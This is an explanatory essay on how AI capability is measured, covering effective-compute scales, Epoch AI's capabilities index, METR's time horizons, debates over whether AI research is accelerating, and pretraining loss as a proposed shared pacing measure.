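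Some order-preserving formulas are more plausible than others. Most people would agree that the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and they could reasonably reject any scale that reversed this. Such judgements rule out extreme distortions, but they are much less useful for comparing gaps of similar size, and nobody's intuition is precise enough to confirm that progress sped up by 90%.

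### The logarithm of effective compute

A tenfold increase in effective compute is the best candidate for a natural unit of capability. Under this proposal, a system's capability is the base-10 logarithm of the compute that a reference method would need to match it. A model that matches a reference run of 10^25 FLOP scores 25, and one that matches a run of 10^26 FLOP scores 26.

Supporters of the proposal note that scores on a typical benchmark follow a symmetrical S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. They estimate that most benchmarks go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved as effective compute grows by a factor of about 3 to 100. Plotted against effective compute itself, the curves would be lopsided, and those for harder tests would be far wider. Psychologists find similar S-shaped curves when they plot people's chances of answering a particular question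 correctly against IQ. The logarithm therefore gives the simplest description of the results, and it resembles the IQ scale.

The regularity is partly due to test designers, who avoid questions that current models already answer and often mix difficulties so that a test stays useful for longer. The proposal still has an advantage over an arbitrary index, because a tenfold increase in FLOP is a definite quantity.

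The scale's main weakness is that it defines capability by the compute the reference method uses. If a developer uses that method with ten times more compute, the model's score always rises by exactly 1, whether the model went from mediocre to great at mathematics or just made a few less spelling mistakes. Diminishing returns to the reference method are therefore impossible by definition, and researchers could not discover how its capability depends on compute, because the scale already fixes that relationship.

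*Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a close precedent from psychology. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensation by the smallest differences people could notice, such as between two sounds of slightly different intensity. He assumed that every just noticeable difference was an equal step in sensation. On that assumption, his data showed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Scientists argued for nearly a century about whether this counted as measurement.

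Researchers could still discover that a new method matches the reference method with less compute. This doesn't require an interval scale, because they only have to establish that two systems are equally capable.

But the size of each step depends on the choice of reference method. Suppose three models built with a new method use 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and matching them with the old method would take 10^23, 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. With the new method as the reference, the two steps between models are both 1. With the old method, they are 2 and 3, so progress across the same models appears to accelerate. If the old method levelled off before it could match the third model, that model would have no score.

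Thomas Larsen raises this problem in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, using the example of the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. If LSTMs stopped improving with scale, switching to transformers could count as a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the difference in capability were small. Larsen adds that prompting a model to reason step by step improves its answers but not its pretraining loss, so a measure based on loss would miss the improvement.

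One way to avoid this circularity is to compare the logarithm of effective compute with a scale that is independent of compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries this with human ability, and warns that the results are speculative. It suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute, along with some gain in speed and in the number of copies, might improve an AI system's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20, or move the system up the distribution of human ability by about 1.2 standard deviations.

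Equal steps on one of these human scales are unequal on the other. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the middle ranks about 300,000th. At two, three and four standard deviations, the ranks are about 50,000th, 2,700th and 63rd, so each step improves the rank by a larger factor (about 6, then 19, then 43). The conversion rate from compute to standard deviations is also uncertain. Exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in compute, while the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests two to six. Such comparisons reopen the question of what effect compute has, but the answer depends on which human scale one picks.

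Temperature once had the same problem. Thermometer liquids expand differently as they warm, so degrees that are evenly spaced on one liquid's scale are uneven on another's. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there was no fact about which liquid expanded most evenly until someone chose a standard. The theory of heat engines gave physicists a better standard, because its temperature scale is the same whatever substance the thermometer contains. A comparable theory of capability would need a unit that predicted success across many kinds of task and didn't change with the reference method. Nobody has such a theory, and in December 2026 Kaplan was still hoping to work with other companies on shared measures for pacing AI development.

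### Money and time as anchors

Researchers could also tie scores to outcomes, such as the money a model earns or the time it saves. Dollars and hours are ratio scales, and people care about them directly.

The money a model earns depends on much more than its capability, including competition and the number of customers. Zhu found that new models usually enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price of the models in the study rose by only about 7% a year, although their capability improved considerably. A small gain in accuracy can also change a model's value abruptly. If a translation program gets 99% of sentences right, a publisher may still pay someone to check every page. At 99.99%, the publisher may stop checking, which would remove most of the cost.

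Measuring capability in time has similar difficulties. METR's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would amount to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. As with scales X and Y, steady progress on one measure is exponential growth on the other. Epoch AI accepts that the things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

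Even a single outcome can give graphs of different shapes. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, and three successive models take one hour, then six minutes, then 36 seconds. The time saved rises from 9 hours to 9.9 and then 9.99, which looks like a plateau. But a graph of speed shows what looks like explosive growth, because the models are 10, 100 and 1,000 times as fast as the expert. Hours and speed are both ratio scales.

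Outcomes are still useful for forecasting the outcomes themselves. A publisher who wants to know what translation will cost in 2030 can forecast the price per page without knowing how capable the translator will be. But an outcome can reach its limit while capability keeps rising. For example, no model can save more than ten hours on a ten-hour task, however capable it becomes.

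## Benchmark indices and task-length measures

Most graphs of recent AI progress use one of two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score with an arbitrary unit. METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of tasks but uses a familiar unit, hours of skilled human work.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can compare models over many years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but so would much better models. WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, is too easy to distinguish OpenAI's o3 from its successors, because all of them would get nearly everything right. But models released around the same time often take some of the same tests, and researchers can use these overlaps to link models that have no test in common.

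*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method that Epoch AI now uses for the ECI. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b is high if the questions are about equally hard, because scores then rise steeply over a narrow range of capability, and low if the test mixes easy and hard questions.

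The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores needed for a complete table. They had already excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have added little overlap. A computer then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values, which takes a few seconds. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that capability rises over time. Plotted against release date, the best models' capabilities still rise by about 0.55 units a year.

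The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the zero by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and the unit by setting its slope to 1, though they could have used another benchmark.

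These choices make WinoGrande scores easy to predict by hand. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1/1.202, or about 83%. The table adds other models and a harder, invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Predicted score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
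| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 7% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 50% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.70 | 98% | 96% |

GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, which corresponds to a gain of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 46 on the invented test. The imaginary successor is another 1.05 units above GPT-5 but gains only 4 more points on WinoGrande.

The published ECI uses the paper's method but a different scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while the paper puts their capabilities at 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4's 1.60 converts to 125. Epoch AI's published score for GPT-4 is 125.8.

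Many of these scores are quite uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 is 114.6 to 132.7, which overlaps with the ranges of models released more than a year later. Its range for the newer Gemini 3 Pro is narrower, from 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because their scores are fixed by definition, so uncertainty about them shows up in the ranges of other models. Scores can also change after a model's release, since every new result alters the fit. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one version of the data and 153.06 in Epoch AI's later list of record-setting models, which ends with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026.

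### What one number misses

A single capability number predicts benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81).

Some of the errors differ by developer. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

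This makes a model's index depend on the mix of tests. If Epoch AI added ten more coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models, even though none of the models had changed. Someone who sees only the index also can't tell whether a two-point rise came from better programming or better vision.

The top of the scale is less reliable than the middle. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in difficulty. The researchers think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

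### How METR measures a time horizon

METR anchors its measure to people, using a method set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's original method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out and then try to improve, fits a curve for each model of the form

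ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The horizon is the t at which p is one half.

Suppose a model has a = 7 and b = 1. The right-hand side is zero when log₂ t = 7, so the model's 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its predicted success rate is 73% on tasks half as long and 27% on tasks twice as long. Its 80% horizon is only about 49 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate.

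A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

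METR measures tasks by how long they take people because that time means something outside the test. A manager who knows nothing about AI benchmarks has some idea of what a two-hour programming job involves. The ECI doesn't use human time, so it can combine benchmarks that nobody has timed people on, but this also makes a score of 150 hard to interpret.

Human time is only a stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared these estimates with the time people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and METR's graph shows them as equal steps. This affects comparisons between periods more than the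 overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The same article puts the doubling time on METR's earlier graph at four months, which would be an eightfold increase each year. Over the whole period from 2019 through 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, an annual increase of less than fourfold.

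Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on a week of open-ended research.

METR also has its own capability index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the statistical model behind it in an appendix. Such an index needs either an arbitrary zero and unit, as the ECI has, or an outside anchor such as human time.

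### How well the two measures agree

Epoch AI's researchers compared their capability scores with METR's earlier time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and used the rest to check it. The line had an R² of 0.85, and the formula was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives just under 4 minutes, about the same as METR's method. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives 3 hours, somewhat more than METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Individual benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

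This agreement is encouraging because METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks are mostly different and the two groups use different methods. It is less impressive because both measures rise strongly over time, and any two quantities that grow every year will correlate, even if they are unrelated. A harder test would be to use the ECI to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

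### Calibrating long tasks

Horizons get harder to measure as they grow. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer until January 2026, when it raised the number to 31 (METR, 2026). It had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite and used expert estimates instead. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that times for long tasks are more likely to be guesses than times for short ones, and warns against taking the exact horizons of the latest models literally.

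Even measured times can be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts and the people who gave up might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for failures, which raised them by 28–47%. On the other hand, the people METR hires are new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

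ErnestScribbler also considered the possibility that the human times were all too long or all too short, by about as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. Every horizon would then shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become about 5 or 28 hours.

The doubling time is far more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the ratios between them stay the same. But an error that grows or shrinks with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and METR would underestimate the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

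### Anthropic's index and the argument over trend breaks

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026 the company's new Mythos Preview model scored about 161, some eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

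Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on where it put the bend in the trend line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth increased by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The larger estimate is based on only two months of progress, so a single unusually good model could account for it.

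The slope matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Anthropic reaches the threshold if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

METR's assessment of November 5 estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR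 suggested that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

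The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) later responded to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, with a different account that treats each laboratory separately. In the public ECI, the best score from any company began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but the slope of their trend roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible without internal data.

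On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after the 2024 change, the industry's best score should now be rising four times as fast as it did before that change, but it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that the bend in Anthropic's trend may be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

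This is a serious alternative, and it could explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers are included. The earlier trend for those developers already contains OpenAI's speed-up, so later progress looks less exceptional by comparison. But a change in a trend can have several causes, and METR also relied on interviews and internal records, most of which Anthropic redacted. The index can't show which explanation is correct because it contains no information about how a company built its models.

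There is also disagreement about whether the slope changed or Anthropic's scores jumped once and then continued rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because their scores continue to rise faster than the old rate after the jump. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

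In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways. In one version, which includes only Anthropic's largest models and allows a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress has recently reached about twice its old pace but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the index may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

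Most versions of the graph show some acceleration on the tasks in these benchmarks, but its size and breadth are much less certain. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both areas, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

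### Saturation and upper bounds

Knowing what today's models cannot do helps in forecasting capability ceilings, but a saturated test doesn't show this. Suppose a model completes every task in a suite whose longest task takes a person 16 hours. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, could be 20 hours or 2,000. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, and if there are no failures, the best-fitting horizon is infinite.

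The ECI has the same problem. Its S-curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so if a model got perfect marks on every benchmark, a higher capability estimate would always fit the data slightly better. Only the penalty for extreme values would stop the model's score from rising forever, and the researchers choose the size of that penalty.

Time-horizon estimates become more uncertain long before a model succeeds at every task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

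The same thing can happen with much shorter horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on problems it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the tests, so the estimate ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

Saturation has already affected a safety decision. Opus 4.6 reached the top of tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of capability in earlier models. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and they said it could not. Their opinion may well have been right, but it is weaker evidence than a test the model had clearly failed.

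Harder tests can restore an upper bound for a while, and METR added much longer tasks in November. But such tests are slow and expensive to make, and models may catch up before the tests are finished. The time horizon is also limited to tasks that people can do, because it depends on how long experts take. It therefore can't measure abilities beyond those of experts, where forecasts of ceilings become most interesting. Unsolved research problems would avoid this limit, but nobody knows how long they would take a person, and once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training.

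### The task set and the missing cost

These measures work reasonably well for ranking models and following trends. The order of the best models usually matches users' experience, and the growth of time horizons remains clear even with large errors in the human timings. The size of any particular score is harder to trust because it depends on the tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the popular graphs greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. This is true if readers take the graphs as forecasts of ordinary research work. But the gap does not make METR's measurements wrong, because METR's tasks are self-contained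 and have clear instructions, while work inside a company is messier. METR itself expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an hour-long task can be easy for a model in one field and impossible in another.

Neither measure accounts for the amount of computation used. METR limits each agent's tokens and time and checks that the limit was high enough, but the time horizon does not depend on how much the agent used within that limit. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5 on its "high" reasoning setting at 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000 tokens of thinking at 149.9. These nearly equal scores don't measure how many operations each company used to train its model or how many the model used to answer the questions.

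## Pretraining loss as a proposed common measure

The ECI and the time horizon both depend on tasks that people have to write, and those tasks keep becoming too easy for new models. Measuring pretraining loss requires only text that the model has not trained on. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed it as a measure that all AI developers could share, and within two weeks METR and Anthropic published replies.

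### Calculating log-perplexity

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability p | −ln p | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
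| 4 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Total | | 4.61 | 6.64 |

The log-perplexity is 4.61/4, or about 1.15. Half of the total comes from the last token, which the model thought unlikely.

Perplexity is e raised to this power, here about 3.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between about three equally likely tokens. According to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech recognition. People in the field had been judging difficulty by vocabulary size, but a thousand words are much easier to recognise if some nearly always follow certain others.

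### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal length for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/4 takes two. The four tokens in the table need 6.64 bits, which is the total loss of 4.61 divided by ln 2. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, compresses a whole file to within about two bits of its ideal length. The recipient decompresses the file one token at a time, running the same model to get the same probabilities.

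If a better model reduces the loss on a text by 10%, the compressed file also shrinks by 10%. Any compressor also implies a set of predictions. If one continuation of a text would take one bit less to store than another, the compressor in effect assigns it twice the probability.

Language models are very good compressors. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) cites a result that DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla compressed short stretches of Wikipedia to a twelfth of their size, not counting the model itself, which takes up far more space than the text. Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format, although its training data was mainly text.

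The photographs help explain why some people connect compression with intelligence. A compressor has to exploit regularities, and some of the regularities a model learns from text are evidently useful elsewhere. According to DoNews's summary, Pachocki sees intelligence as the compression of the world's regularities and prediction as the way to test it.

### The scaling law and its floor

Loss also follows scaling laws. Plotted against model size, data or compute on logarithmic axes, it forms a nearly straight line over many orders of magnitude. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, developers will risk a year of a computing cluster's time on a prediction made by extending that line.

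The line can't stay straight forever, because some of the error would remain however large the model became. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted a formula that allows for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

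The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and training data would need about a hundred times the compute, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove, but reduces the total loss by only 6%.

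E exists because some text is unpredictable, so it does not mark the point where AI runs out of room to improve. If a book lists the results of fair coin tosses, no predictor, however intelligent, can achieve an average loss below ln 2, about 0.69 per toss. This limits how well anyone can predict the book, but not how capable a predictor could be at anything else.

Getting close to the loss floor could also require abilities far beyond those of the people who wrote the text. A mathematician may spend a month on a problem and then print the answer directly below it. To predict that answer confidently, a model would have to solve the problem before reading the next token.

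Such abilities might barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9/10,000, or about 0.0002, which is about a hundredth of the yearly improvement in OpenAI's loss before 2026. Yet the new model might be able to do research that the old one could not. The last small reduction in loss before the floor could bring many such advances or very few.

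Nobody has observed E directly, either. It is extrapolated from models of limited size to infinite size. When researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the same training runs, they estimated E at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. That difference is as large as the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the example above.

### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private source code. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation between OpenAI staff, the company likes this test because it knows the code is not on the internet, so a model can't do well by having memorised it. The staff joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

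Pachocki's post of November 22 gave log-perplexity figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, which was at about 0.99. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that he associates this level with fluent conversation and the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

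These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's because they were measured on different text. They also cover a narrow range. DoNews converts a loss of 0.99 to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%, while the models went from chatting to producing new mathematics. Either small improvements in prediction bring large gains in capability, or much of the gain came from something else.

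Like Larsen, Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

His purpose was partly practical. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz quotes a post by Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development, but thought it much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

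### The fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a bend in February 2026. They left out an unreleased internal model. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, compared with just under one at the later rate. With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range across different fits as roughly four to ten.

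In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

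Anthropic's figures, which came out later, fit this account fairly well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its backlog, and a forecast that extended the steep trend into 2027 would be badly wrong. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so catching up may be only part of the explanation.

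Other explanations concern the measurement. Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI tests its models on code, and that developers now focus more on code in training. Loss on code could then fall quickly without a similar improvement elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested a related concern on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little depending on which he used. This weakens Ord's objection but does not remove it, because Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or use its private code.

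The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

If the tokenizer change reduced the number of tokens by 3%, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 per token would be equivalent to about 0.877 per old token (0.904 × 0.97). The hidden improvement of 0.027 would be more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Failing to correct for the change would therefore make the earlier line too flat and exaggerate the acceleration. It would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

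Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Comparing companies is harder, because each one uses its own private code. A common measure would need a text that every company could test its models on and none had trained on. Newly written text would work until it entered a company's training data.

### Anthropic's reply

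Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain why they were a poor measure. On December 4 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, did both. He called loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning.

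oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the examples he gave. The scores are on Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
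| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3, by a margin equal to more than a year of OpenAI's earlier progress, but scores 12 points lower on the index. The index has its own weaknesses, including its dependence on the choice of benchmarks, but a few unrepresentative tests are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

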